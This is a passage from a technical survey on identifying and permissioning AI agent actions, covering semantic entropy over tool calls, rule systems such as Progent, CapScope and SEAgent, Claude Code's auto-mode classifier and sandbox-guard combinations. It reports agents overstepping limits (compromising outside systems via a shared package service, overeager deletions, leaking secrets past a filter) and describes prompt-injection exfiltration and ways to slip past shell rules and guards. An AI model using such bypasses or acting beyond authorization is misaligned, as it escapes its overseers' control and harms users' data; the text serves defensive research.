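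Network access has the same problem, since a rule that only allows or blocks connections to the mail server applies equally to a report about duplicates and a fraudulent payment request. *Sandlock* (2026), a Linux sandbox for code written by agents, also supports rules for particular websites and the HTTP routes within them. These are closer to CELLMATE's named actions, although somebody still has to work out what each route does. The kernel enforces Sandlock's fixed rules, such as which folders a program may write to, and a separate mechanism handles decisions that depend on what the program is doing.

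A sandbox acts while a script is running, so it may stop the script too late to prevent every unwanted effect. If it stops the office agent's script at `q3-final.pdf`, the script may already have deleted several other files. Sandlock can make file changes reversible, so a harness could undo a failed script's deletions, but it could not recall an email the script had already sent. The builder should therefore block network access inside scripts and keep `send_email` as a separate typed tool.

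## Grouping differently worded actions by meaning

Semantic clustering compares several proposals for the same step and groups those with the same meaning, whereas parsers, schemas and sandboxes identify an action from a single model output. Researchers mostly use clustering to measure an agent's uncertainty about what to do next.

The method comes from question answering. A model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris" one time and "It's Paris" the next, and comparing the strings would count this as disagreement. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between meanings instead.

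### From ten proposals to one number

Just after the office agent reads the three file names and their checksums, the harness prompts the model ten times for its next step, without carrying out any of the answers, and receives ten differently worded sentences. In seven, the model proposes deleting `q3-copy.pdf`. In two, it proposes emailing the finance team to ask whether anybody needs the copy, and in one it proposes deleting `q3-final.pdf`.

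The harness then decides which pairs of proposals are equivalent and puts equivalent ones in the same group, which gives groups of 7, 2 and 1. Finally, it computes the entropy

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of proposals in group c. If every string counts as its own group, each share is 0.1 and the entropy is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. With the three groups, it is

0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.16 bits.

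An entropy of 3.32 bits corresponds to ten equally likely options and 1.16 bits to about 2.2, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about wording.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) applies the method to function calls, also with ten samples. One version counts the samples in each group, as above, and another weights each sample by the probability that the model gave its text. In both versions, a group's weight estimates π(a | s), the total probability of all texts that lead to action a, which nobody can compute directly. The estimate is rough with only ten samples. An action with a probability of 5 percent will be absent from all ten samples about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so ten harmless proposals are weak evidence that the agent would never delete the corrected table.

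### Deciding which proposals are equivalent

The test for equivalence determines which actions are grouped together. The table shows the results of four tests on pairs of actions in the office, assuming the agent also has a shell tool.

| Pair of actions | Tool name | Name and arguments | Meaning, as judged by a model | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_file` on `q3-copy.pdf` or on `q3-final.pdf` | Same | Different | Different | Different |
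| `delete_file` on `q3-copy.pdf`, or `rm reports/q3-copy.pdf` in the shell | Different | Different | Depends on the judge | Same |
| Two emails that report one deletion in different words | Same | Different | Same | Different, because the stored messages differ |

Comparing tool names takes the least computation. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) computes entropy over 17 actions (16 tools and a reply to the user), with a maximum of log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits. It reads the probability of each tool name directly from the model's token probabilities, so it needs no repeated sampling. The paper also adds up the probabilities of the two tools that re-read changeable data. A fall in this total shows that the agent has become less likely to check the current state again. But in the office example, comparing names would merge the ten proposals into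 groups of 8 and 2, with an entropy of 0.72 bits, and would not distinguish the proposal to delete the corrected table from the others in the larger group.

Comparing arguments as well keeps that proposal separate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* tests an exact text comparison and a comparison that ignores the order of named arguments, so that two calls match if they pass the same inputs to the same function. This works for file names but not for free text. *Tools in the Loop* (2025) gives the example of a tool that is itself a language model, which an agent can ask the same question in many different words. For such tools, it recommends computing entropy over groups of equivalent calls.

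### Asking a model whether two actions match

Semantic entropy originally used entailment to compare texts. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two texts count as equivalent if each entails the other. Even for ordinary answers to questions, the resulting groups are imperfect. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared groups from entailment and from embeddings with groups made by people. On three measures of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.89.

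In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) checked how well such judgments work for tool calls. They sorted 2,640 pairs of calls by program and had GPT-4.1 judge each pair. The table shows GPT-4.1's judgments as percentages.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Equivalent | Unclear | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool, same arguments | 1,602 | 97.6 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
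| Same tool, different arguments | 343 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 93.9 |
| Different tools | 695 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

They also labeled 30 pairs by hand and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 29 of them. Four other language models agreed with GPT-4.1 on 95 to 98 percent of sampled pairs, but DeBERTa-v3-large, a smaller model trained to judge entailment between ordinary sentences, agreed on only 41.6 percent. A standard entailment model taken from a question-answering project is therefore likely to group tool calls poorly.

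These figures mostly show that GPT-4.1 can reproduce a comparison of names and arguments, which a few lines of code can do without error. A model is useful only where its judgment correctly differs from that comparison. GPT-4.1 judged about 21 pairs with different arguments equivalent, and some of them may have been, but how many can't be determined from the table. It also found no equivalent pair among the 695 with different tools. If it also judged `delete_file` and the shell command `rm` not equivalent, it would treat two ways of deleting the same file as a contradiction.

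### A cascade of rules

This problem is common with coding agents because they can search or edit the same file with many different commands. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) handles it with a fixed series of rules, each with a confidence value, and the first rule that matches an action determines its group.

| Rule | Two steps are equivalent if | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identical content | Their content has the same checksum | 1.0 |
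| Same scope | They target the same function, class or module | 0.90 |
| Overlapping lines | They read or edit regions of a file that overlap by at least 30 percent | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Similar commands | They use commands of the same kind, such as the search programs `grep` and `rg`, and their wording overlaps enough | 0.70 to 0.85 |

The last rule requires the number of words the commands share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two, to exceed 0.5. The software can also send unclear cases to a language model, but Sahoo and colleagues switched this off to keep the results reproducible.

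They used the rules to merge successful traces of the same task into a graph of known good routes, then compared other traces with it. They classed 10.7 percent of 1,136 successful runs by eight models as lucky, meaning that the agent reached a working fix through a weak process, such as blindly repeating failed attempts or never testing the result. However, 15 of these 122 lucky runs were merely unusual, because the agent had found a valid solution that the graph did not contain.

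When Sahoo and colleagues varied the threshold for overlapping lines from 0.1 to 0.5 and the threshold for similar wording from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of lucky runs and the ranking of the models stayed the same. Raising both thresholds to 1.0 changed none of the graphs. The conclusions therefore don't depend on the approximate matches, so they provide little evidence that those matches are correct.

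The rules are suitable for checking whether an agent worked on the right part of a program. They would be a poor basis for permissions, because an edit that repairs a function and an edit that breaks it have the same scope and can count as one action.

### Running the proposals

A harness can also compare what the proposals do, much as Jericho tests commands by their effect on the game. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) groups programs that behave the same way, even if their code looks different. It compares their behavior using symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for many possible inputs. The system then computes the entropy over the groups and declines to answer if the entropy is too high.

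The office harness could run each of the ten proposals in a fresh copy of the reports folder and compare the files that remain. This would correctly match `delete_file` with `rm`, but it would not show whether two differently worded emails are equivalent, since that depends on how their recipients react.

### GraphACM: comparing actions at matching states

An agent's uncertainty at one step may matter less than whether it can finish the task. Grouping can be extended to whole tasks by running the task several times and grouping identical action sequences, but one extra `list_files` at the start makes a sequence different from all the others, even if every later action is the same. Comparing the runs step by step also fails, because the extra action shifts everything after it.

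Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, solve this by comparing actions only where different runs reach the same state. A state includes both the condition of the environment and what the agent has already learned. For each state v that at least two runs visit, they compute

S_v = number of pairs of runs that chose the same action / number of all pairs

In one household task, five of ten runs began by looking around and the other five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 10 + 10 = 20 agree, so S_v = 0.44. Later, all ten runs reached a second countertop and did the same things from then on, so S_v was 1. For the office agent's ten proposals, 21 + 1 = 22 pairs agree, so S_v is 0.49. On average, S_v equals the probability that two independent runs choose the same action in that state.

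The score for the whole task is

S_G = Σ n_v S_v / total number of actions in all runs

where n_v is the number of runs that visited state v. States that only one run visited count as zero, so runs that go separate ways lower the score.

Ma and colleagues ran every task ten times with each of three models: GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They used 134 tasks from ALFWorld (the simulated household), 168 from AppWorld (where agents operate simulated apps by writing Python) and 200 from WebShop (a simulated online shop). A task counted as successful if at least half of its ten runs succeeded. They then used AUROC to measure how well S_G separated successful from failed tasks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful task ranks above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

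Comparing actions state by state gave an average AUROC of 0.811. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.769, and the best earlier measure of consistency gave 0.729. Entropy over groups of identical whole sequences gave 0.632, and on AppWorld it was no better than chance.

In these results, two actions matched only if they had the same name and arguments. Ma and colleagues repeated the analysis with names alone, and the average fell to 0.794. The table gives the average AUROC of the three models on each benchmark.

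| Benchmark | Names only | Names and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.879 | 0.930 |
| AppWorld | 0.837 | 0.831 |
| WebShop | 0.667 | 0.673 |

Arguments matter in ALFWorld because it has few commands. "Go to" alone makes up 41 to 60 percent of the steps, and only its argument shows whether the agent went to the fridge or the cabinet. In AppWorld, the models called between 173 and 227 different functions, whose names already distinguish most decisions. Requiring identical arguments there can separate calls that differ only in a minor setting. But the differences on AppWorld and WebShop are small enough to be noise, so only ALFWorld gives a strong reason to prefer one test. The office agent resembles ALFWorld in that it has few tools, and a call to `delete_file` means little without the name of the file.

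Consistency predicted success least well on WebShop. Runs there follow a fixed pattern of searching, opening a product, choosing options and buying, so an agent can buy the wrong product the same way every time. Some WebShop tasks with no successful runs had high consistency scores.

The method also needs several complete runs from the same starting point. Like Jericho's save-and-restore tests, this is rarely possible in live work, but a harness can still collect ten proposed actions at a single step without running any of them.

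### Equivalence depends on the task and the state

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey, argues that methods for comparing sentences do not carry over to actions, because whether two actions are the same depends on their consequences as well as on language. Two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical calls may return different results if something has changed in between.

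Whether two differently worded actions are equivalent can depend on the state of the environment. A query for everyone in the finance team and a query for everyone on the fourth floor return the same names if the finance team has that floor to itself, but they stop being equivalent when somebody from another team moves in. Identically worded actions can also differ in effect. `delete_file("q3-copy.pdf")` removes a duplicate while `q3.pdf` is in the same folder, but it removes the folder's only copy once a colleague has moved `q3.pdf` elsewhere.

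Whether two actions count as the same also depends on the task. `q3.pdf` and `q3-copy.pdf` have the same contents, so for an agent that only needs to read the report, opening either file is the same action. Deleting either one also frees the same amount of space. But if a colleague's spreadsheet links to `q3.pdf`, deleting that file breaks the link. Someone comparing the two delete calls would have to know about the spreadsheet to see that they differ.

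GraphACM addresses part of the objection by comparing actions only in matching states. The difficulty then is defining a state, which Ma and colleagues had to do separately for each benchmark. In AppWorld, two runs are in the same state if they have made the same successful changes and received answers to the same requests for information. A definition for the office that left out the location of `q3.pdf` would treat the folder before and after the move as the same state.

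Lin and colleagues add that disagreement between runs comes partly from the model and partly from an environment that responds differently each time. Some of it is harmless, because an agent may switch between equally good actions. High entropy is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent is confused.

### When similarity is not transitive

Groups make sense only if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) includes this requirement in its definition of semantic clusters, but similarity tests often violate it. *Semantic Uncertainty* states that its entailment test is not strictly transitive, so the groups might depend on the order of comparisons.

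Under the rule for overlapping lines, the same agent behaviour can produce different entropies depending on which passage comes first. Suppose that in three runs an agent reads lines 1–100, 51–150 and 101–200 of a file, respectively. The middle passage overlaps each of the others by 50 lines, but the outer two share no lines. If a program compares each new passage with the first member of every group, starting with the middle passage produces one group and an entropy of 0. Starting with lines 1–100 produces two groups and an entropy of 0.92 bits.

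Sahoo and colleagues tested, on a single task, how much the merging order matters. They merged each of ten combinations of four traces in six different orders. The order affected how well the resulting graph separated successful from failed runs for three of the combinations, and made no difference for the other seven. Overall, the order accounted for 36 percent of the variance in the separation scores, and the choice of traces accounted for the rest.

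Mathematical guarantees can also depend on transitivity. Abichandani and colleagues define the disagreement between two actions as 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. Let U be the expected disagreement between two independent runs from the same state, summed over all future steps, with later steps weighted less. They prove that if U is below 0.25, one group of equivalent actions has a probability of at least 1 − 2U at the next step. If U is 0.1, for example, that group has a probability of at least 80 percent. The proof assumes that the judge's verdicts divide all actions into groups that don't overlap, but an imperfect judge's verdicts may not.

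A builder can avoid the problem by giving every output exactly one label from a fixed list and comparing the labels, since equality is transitive. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) uses six labels: choose option A, choose option B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, and invalid or unmapped (for unusable text). This method requires someone to know the possible actions in advance.

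### Choosing the strategy before writing the text

Possible actions are especially hard to list in conversation, because almost any sentence is allowed. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) reverse the usual order by first fixing a finite set of strategies, then having a language model write text to carry out the chosen one. In a debate, the strategies are appeals to logic, the speaker's character or the audience's emotions. In a negotiation over trading fruit, they are tones such as "calm", "assertive" and "submissive", and in scheduling a meeting, they are the days of the week to propose.

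Standard algorithms from game theory can work on a dialogue when players choose from a finite set of strategies. Gemp and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly measures how much a player would have gained from a different choice and shifts toward the better choices. In 200 generated debate games, where a player scored either 0 or 1, switching from unguided text to the algorithm's strategies gained a player 0.106 on average. Once both players followed the algorithm, a player could gain only 0.024 by switching again.

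A second algorithm can expand the set of instructions. It generates new ones at random, tests them against the current best mix of strategies and adds the most successful one. In the fruit negotiation, it added "angry", then "relaxed", then "enthusiastic". It can try only a finite number of instructions, so it never covers everything a negotiator could do.

This approach needs no clustering, because the requested strategy is already known. But the text may not follow that strategy. A separate model correctly identified the strategy from the text of a debate in 75 of 100 cases, compared with an average of about 33 for guessing. The experiments used PaLM 2, a model from 2023, and current models probably follow such instructions more reliably. Even a text that follows its instruction perfectly can contain other content, just as the free-text body of a typed email can.

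### Why a group should not decide what may run

A measurement can tolerate some mistakes in grouping. If a judge wrongly puts the proposal to delete `q3-final.pdf` in the group of seven, the entropy falls from 1.16 to 0.72 bits. Over hundreds of tasks, entropy may still be a useful measure of which tasks the agent handles reliably, despite such errors. The same calculation works on logged actions, as the section on monitoring explains.

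Averaging cannot offset a mistake in a decision to run an action. Suppose the harness automatically allowed any call that a judge considered equivalent to one the user had already approved. After the user approved deleting `q3-copy.pdf`, the same mistake would let the agent delete the corrected table. An attacker who can influence the agent's text could also keep trying different wordings until one misled the judge. Similarly, one mislabelled event can make the conclusion of a proof about the agent's actions false.

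Agreement between proposals does not mean that the agent has permission to act. If all ten proposals were to delete `q3-final.pdf`, the entropy would be 0, the lowest possible value, whether or not the agent was allowed to delete the file. Ma and colleagues warn against using consistency alone to authorise actions with serious consequences.

Entropy can still help a harness that uses it only to add checks. With a limit of 1 bit, the office harness would stop at 1.16 bits and ask the user which file to delete. Below the limit, it would apply its usual permission rules to the exact call it is about to run.

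## Writing permission rules over the action space

Once the harness has identified the exact call the agent is trying to make, the reference monitor applies rules to decide whether to run it. Security engineers require complete mediation, meaning that the monitor checks every request and nothing can bypass it. In the office, `delete_file`, the shell and every script would all have to pass the same check before deleting a file.

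*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which mediation was incomplete. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, with some of the models' own safeguards turned off, agents ran in separate sandboxes with restricted network access. They could all reach a shared service for downloading software packages, and the restriction on direct connections did not cover requests that this service sent to the internet for them. Through it, the agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

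The same paper names two conditions for reliable enforcement. The rules must be in a formal language with a precise meaning, and they must apply to a well-defined set of actions, such as the system calls of an operating system. Android meets both conditions because an app performs a fixed set of tasks and its developer picks from a fixed list of permissions. An agent's action space is open because the agent can combine tools as it works, visit any web address and produce sequences of any length. People also give agents instructions such as "do not share sensitive data", and no formal language can define "sensitive" for every context. A formal rule translates such an instruction correctly only if it allows and forbids the same actions as the instruction in every state the agent can reach, which nobody can check completely because the instruction is ambiguous.

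A builder can limit the set of named actions an agent can take, even though English itself is imprecise. If an office agent has three typed tools, the builder only has to write rules about three names.

### Rules for the office agent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, a system that checks tool calls against rules, write each rule in the form

E t when { conditions }, fallback f

where E is "allow" or "forbid", t is the name of a tool, and the conditions test the call's arguments. The fallback f replaces a blocked call. It can end the run, ask the user or return a message to the agent. For the office agent, the rules might be:

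```
forbid send_email  when { not (to in ["finance@example.com"]) },
                   fallback return "Email only the finance team."
allow  send_email  when { to in ["finance@example.com"] }
allow  delete_file when { path in ["reports/q3-copy.pdf"] }
allow  list_files  when { path == "reports" }
```

The allow rules appear without fallbacks because those would never run. For each call, Progent checks the rules that name the tool, starting with the forbid rules, and blocks the call if none applies. An email to `it@example.com` is valid under the tool's schema, but the forbid rule blocks it because this task doesn't involve the IT team. A call to delete `reports/q3-final.pdf` matches no rule, so Progent blocks it.

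A rule's conditions can test only the action's arguments. They can't express "delete a file only if another file has the same checksum", because the checksum is not an argument of `delete_file`. Something else has to identify the duplicates and put their names in the rule.

Progent gives this job to a language model, which writes the first rules from the user's request and can propose changes after each tool result. Before the agent has listed the folder, the rules might allow it to delete any file in `reports`. After the listing, the model would reduce this to `q3-copy.pdf`. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

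A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, checks this condition. Adding `payroll.pdf` to the list would fail the check and need approval. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, because permissions can only shrink unless someone approves an expansion.

But a smaller set of permissions can still allow the wrong action. Suppose a misleading file name causes the model to list `q3-final.pdf` for deletion instead of `q3-copy.pdf`. The first rules already allowed that deletion, so the change counts as a reduction and takes effect without approval. Ordinary code that compares checksums would produce the list more safely.

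Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Its attacks are prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. In both tests, the researchers assumed a careless user who approved every expansion. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of the proposed changes were expansions, so this review would take little effort.

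Progent slightly reduced task completion when there was no attack. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* cites a drop from 79.4 to 76.3 percent on AgentDojo. Under attack, completion rose from 54.0 to 61.3 percent. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that trick the agent into booking a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent cannot detect misuse of a permission that the task requires.

Sometimes nobody can list the right recipient in advance, so *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also restricts where an argument may come from. Such a rule could accept an address the user typed but reject the same address if it came from a document in the folder.

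### The same rules over clicks and shell text

Progent's rule syntax would accept `forbid click when { x == 246 and y == 1023 }`, but those coordinates can land on a different button on the next page. Shi and colleagues state that Progent cannot handle graphical interfaces, and suggest that future rules could confine clicks to one region of the screen. Such a rule could keep the agent inside the webmail window, but it would not stop it from deleting a message there.

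Like the token-level rules described earlier, rules over shell text match wording instead of effects. A rule against "q3-final" would miss `rm reports/q3-f*`, which the shell expands to the full name. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code calls patterns meant to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". Claude Code splits compound commands and checks each part, but a rule against `git push` still does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. The documentation warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends a sandbox when a restriction must hold.

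Allowing a program by name can be just as risky. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which allowed `ping`, a program that tests network connections, to run without asking the user. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. ShellPlan and CELLMATE, described earlier, avoid such problems by translating commands or web requests into a limited set of actions before applying rules.

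### CapScope: permissions by type of effect

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, attach permissions to effects instead of tools. In their system, CapScope, a permission is a pair

Cap[e, φ]

where e is an effect type (read, write or execute) and φ is a condition on the arguments. The permission covers a call to tool t with arguments a when

eff(t) = e and φ(a) is true

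where eff(t) is the tool's effect type. One write permission for a folder therefore covers every tool that writes files. These types are coarser than the effect and reversibility classes described earlier, and they do not separate an edit from a deletion.

For files, φ tests whether the path lies inside a permitted folder after resolving shortcuts such as `..`. A text pattern that allows any path beginning with `reports/` would accept `reports/../payroll.pdf`, which is outside the folder.

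For the shell, φ has to interpret free text again. CapScope parses the command, rejects embedded substitutions, splits compound commands and checks whether each part begins with a permitted prefix. Permission to run `pytest`, a program that runs a project's tests, covers `pytest tests/` but not `pytest` followed by an unapproved command. However, `pytest` also runs the project's own code, which could delete a file. CapScope removes output redirections before the check, so a permitted `grep` search could overwrite `q3-final.pdf` by sending its output there. Bouras and colleagues rely on a separate sandbox to prevent such effects.

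CapScope also gives each agent its own permissions. Before any agent opens a file, a model uses the user's request and the names of the project's files to predict which permissions the task will need. Software checks this prediction and sets it as a fixed limit. When one agent delegates work to another, it can pass on only permissions within that limit. If the office used one agent to read documents and another to delete files, an instruction hidden in a document could not make the first agent delete anything.

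To test this, Bouras and colleagues used five small Python repairs and hid a malicious instruction in one of five places, such as a README file or the output of a test. With four sets of permissions and three repetitions, this made

4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 runs.

| Permissions | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
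| One set of rules per task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list was almost useless because it named only familiar dangers such as `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, while the attacks were ordinary edits and commands. Rules written for the task had to permit the edits the repair needed, and they gave every agent that permission. Agents completed as many repairs under CapScope as under those rules, and far fewer attacks got through.

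Only two of CapScope's seven repair failures happened because the ceiling lacked a needed permission. In two others, an agent without write permission found the right fix, but the fix never reached the agent that could apply it. The last three had passing tests but ran out of time. Agents often repeated a request after it was refused, which may explain part of the delay. The evaluation used only one model, Qwen3.5-Flash. Larger projects would probably need permissions that are harder to predict.

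### SEAgent: rules about where information has been

Progent and CapScope check each call separately, so their rules let the office agent read a salary file and then email its contents to the finance team if each call is permitted. SEAgent, the system presented in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), has rules about how information flows between calls. It keeps a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved in a request, with an arrow wherever information passes from one to another. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, the type of operation, its sensitivity, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is personal. Each rule has a path through the graph, a condition on the labels and a verdict. One such rule blocks `send_email` whenever information could have reached it from a highly sensitive tool with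 personal output, even through other agents.

If the tool for reading salary files has these two labels, SEAgent blocks any email after the tool is used, even a harmless summary of deleted duplicates, because the rule does not check whether the email contains salary data. Rules about the order of actions, which a later section covers, can have the same drawback.

When no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action, while Progent and CapScope block it. A forgotten rule can therefore let an attack through in SEAgent, but in the other two systems it usually makes a legitimate task fail.

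On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded against SEAgent, while 39.1 percent succeeded against an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's effect on ordinary work with API-Bank. With its memory component on, 68.29 percent of tool calls were correct, compared with 72.97 percent for the unprotected agent. On tasks that needed two tools, the figure fell from 74.39 to 50.00 percent. The memory component, which selects what the agent sees from earlier rounds, may have caused this drop.

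A separate test without that component produced two false alarms. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "untrusted", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Relabelling Wikipedia as trusted would have prevented both, but it would also have let through text that an attacker had added to an article. Because the attacks and the ordinary tasks came from different benchmarks, the results do not show how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks these rules would block.

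### Letting a model judge each action

There are some instructions that none of the three systems can enforce. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of written security rules for Claude Code, gives the example "never commit secrets", which concerns the content of a file. Claude Code's permission patterns don't inspect that content, but a language model can, and it can also take the user's request into account.

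Claude Code's auto mode uses a model in this way. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it had become the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads, searches and edits inside the project normally run without a model's review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier model, which decides whether to block them. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If that stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about the case before deciding. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user.

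The table shows the error rates that Anthropic published for this design, in percent.

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 calls by Anthropic employees) | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6 | 17 |
| Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8 | 5.7 |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared branches of a project after a vague request to clean up. The classifier meant to catch these actions was tested on only 52 cases, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Clearer instructions may reduce these errors. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*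 (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code and found that they work better when the scope of authorisation is explicit.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or most tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. This makes it harder to manipulate but removes useful evidence. In the office, it would receive a request to remove duplicates and a call to delete `q3-final.pdf`, but not the checksums, so it would have to judge from the file's name. A rule that allowed only the actual duplicates to be deleted would block the call without a model.

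*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a model cannot serve as a dependable reference monitor because it has no precise contract. Nobody has specified which actions it should allow after which histories, so nobody can prove that it will enforce the intended rules. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defenses, shows how much the history can matter. It recorded auto mode's verdicts on a fixed set of calls proposed by the agent. When the instruction to make those calls was in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every one. That may be reasonable if the user wants the action, but it means that nobody can list the permitted calls in advance.

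Anthropic replies that most people do not review actions carefully, since users approve nearly all permission prompts. In the experiment with 1,053 testers described earlier, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89 percent, while people caught 13.6 percent. Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that auto mode allowed. That leaves 110 that both missed, so adding these reviewers to auto mode would have caught six of the 116 commands it missed.

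The comparison has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would not harm their own projects. The commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike many of the overeager actions in the earlier test. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was also less common in auto mode (2.4 percent) than with manual approval (6.3 percent). But users of the two modes may have been doing different work.

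For prompt injection, the choice of model can matter more than the permission check. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run a test with 72 attack scenarios and ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate without permission checks was only 0.09 percent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03 percent succeeded with full access and 5.83 percent with Codex's automatic reviewer. Researchers optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so other attacks might give different results. Still, the large reductions that Progent achieved with GPT-4o probably overstate what rules add to the most resistant current models.

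The objection and the reply are compatible because they compare the classifier with different things. It is less predictable than a formal rule and more attentive than a tired user. A builder can use both by letting the model refuse calls that the rules allow, but never permit calls that they forbid:

allowed calls = A(P) ∩ J

where J is the set of calls that the model accepts. If the model wrongly accepts a call, the rules still apply. If it wrongly refuses one, the agent loses time or has to ask the user. In the office, the rules would fix the recipient and the files that the agent may delete, and the model would read the email for anything resembling a payment request.

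Claude Code follows this order for rules that forbid an action, but an allow rule can let a command skip the classifier. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created allow rules for shell commands. Many of these rules, such as permission to run any Python program, in effect allowed everything. Auto mode therefore ignores such broad rules. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

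### Combining a guard with a sandbox

Rules and model judges are both guards, so they evaluate the proposed call, while a sandbox checks what the program tries to do as it runs. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* compares the information available to each.

| Action | The guard sees | The sandbox sees |
|---|---|---|
| Write a file | The path in the call | The file that the path leads to |
| Send a web request | The destination and the content | The network destination |
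| Run a shell command | The text of the command | The files and connections it tries to use |

A guard can miss an action whose text looks harmless. In one of the paper's tests, the agent wrote to a path that was an alias for a protected file. The guard allowed the call, but the sandbox blocked it because it checked the file the alias pointed to. However, a sandbox usually cannot evaluate the content of a request to an approved server.

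Permission rules and sandboxing can also undermine each other. A sandbox without network access blocks legitimate uploads, so a builder may have the harness send approved requests from outside the sandbox. The paper reports tests of this arrangement in a pilot and a larger set of tasks, with each task run twice.

| Protection | Harm in pilot attacks | Ordinary pilot tasks completed | Harm in larger set of attacks | Ordinary tasks completed in larger set |
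|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with approved requests sent from outside | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a search for secrets | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm, but half of the ordinary tasks in the larger set failed because they needed the network. Sending approved requests from outside the sandbox made those tasks work again but also allowed some of the leaks, because the guard checked only a request's destination, not its contents. The search for secrets looked for complete lines from a sensitive file. In the larger set, the agent got past this search in both runs of one task by sending the secret value without its label.

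In a smaller follow-up, the harness allowed only a few exact messages. This stopped both attacks but also both harmless uploads, which contained a backslash and the letter "n" where the rule required a line break. When the rule treated the two as equivalent, the harness blocked the attacks and delivered the harmless messages. These tests used one local model and tasks the researchers wrote themselves, so they show how the combination can fail but not how often.

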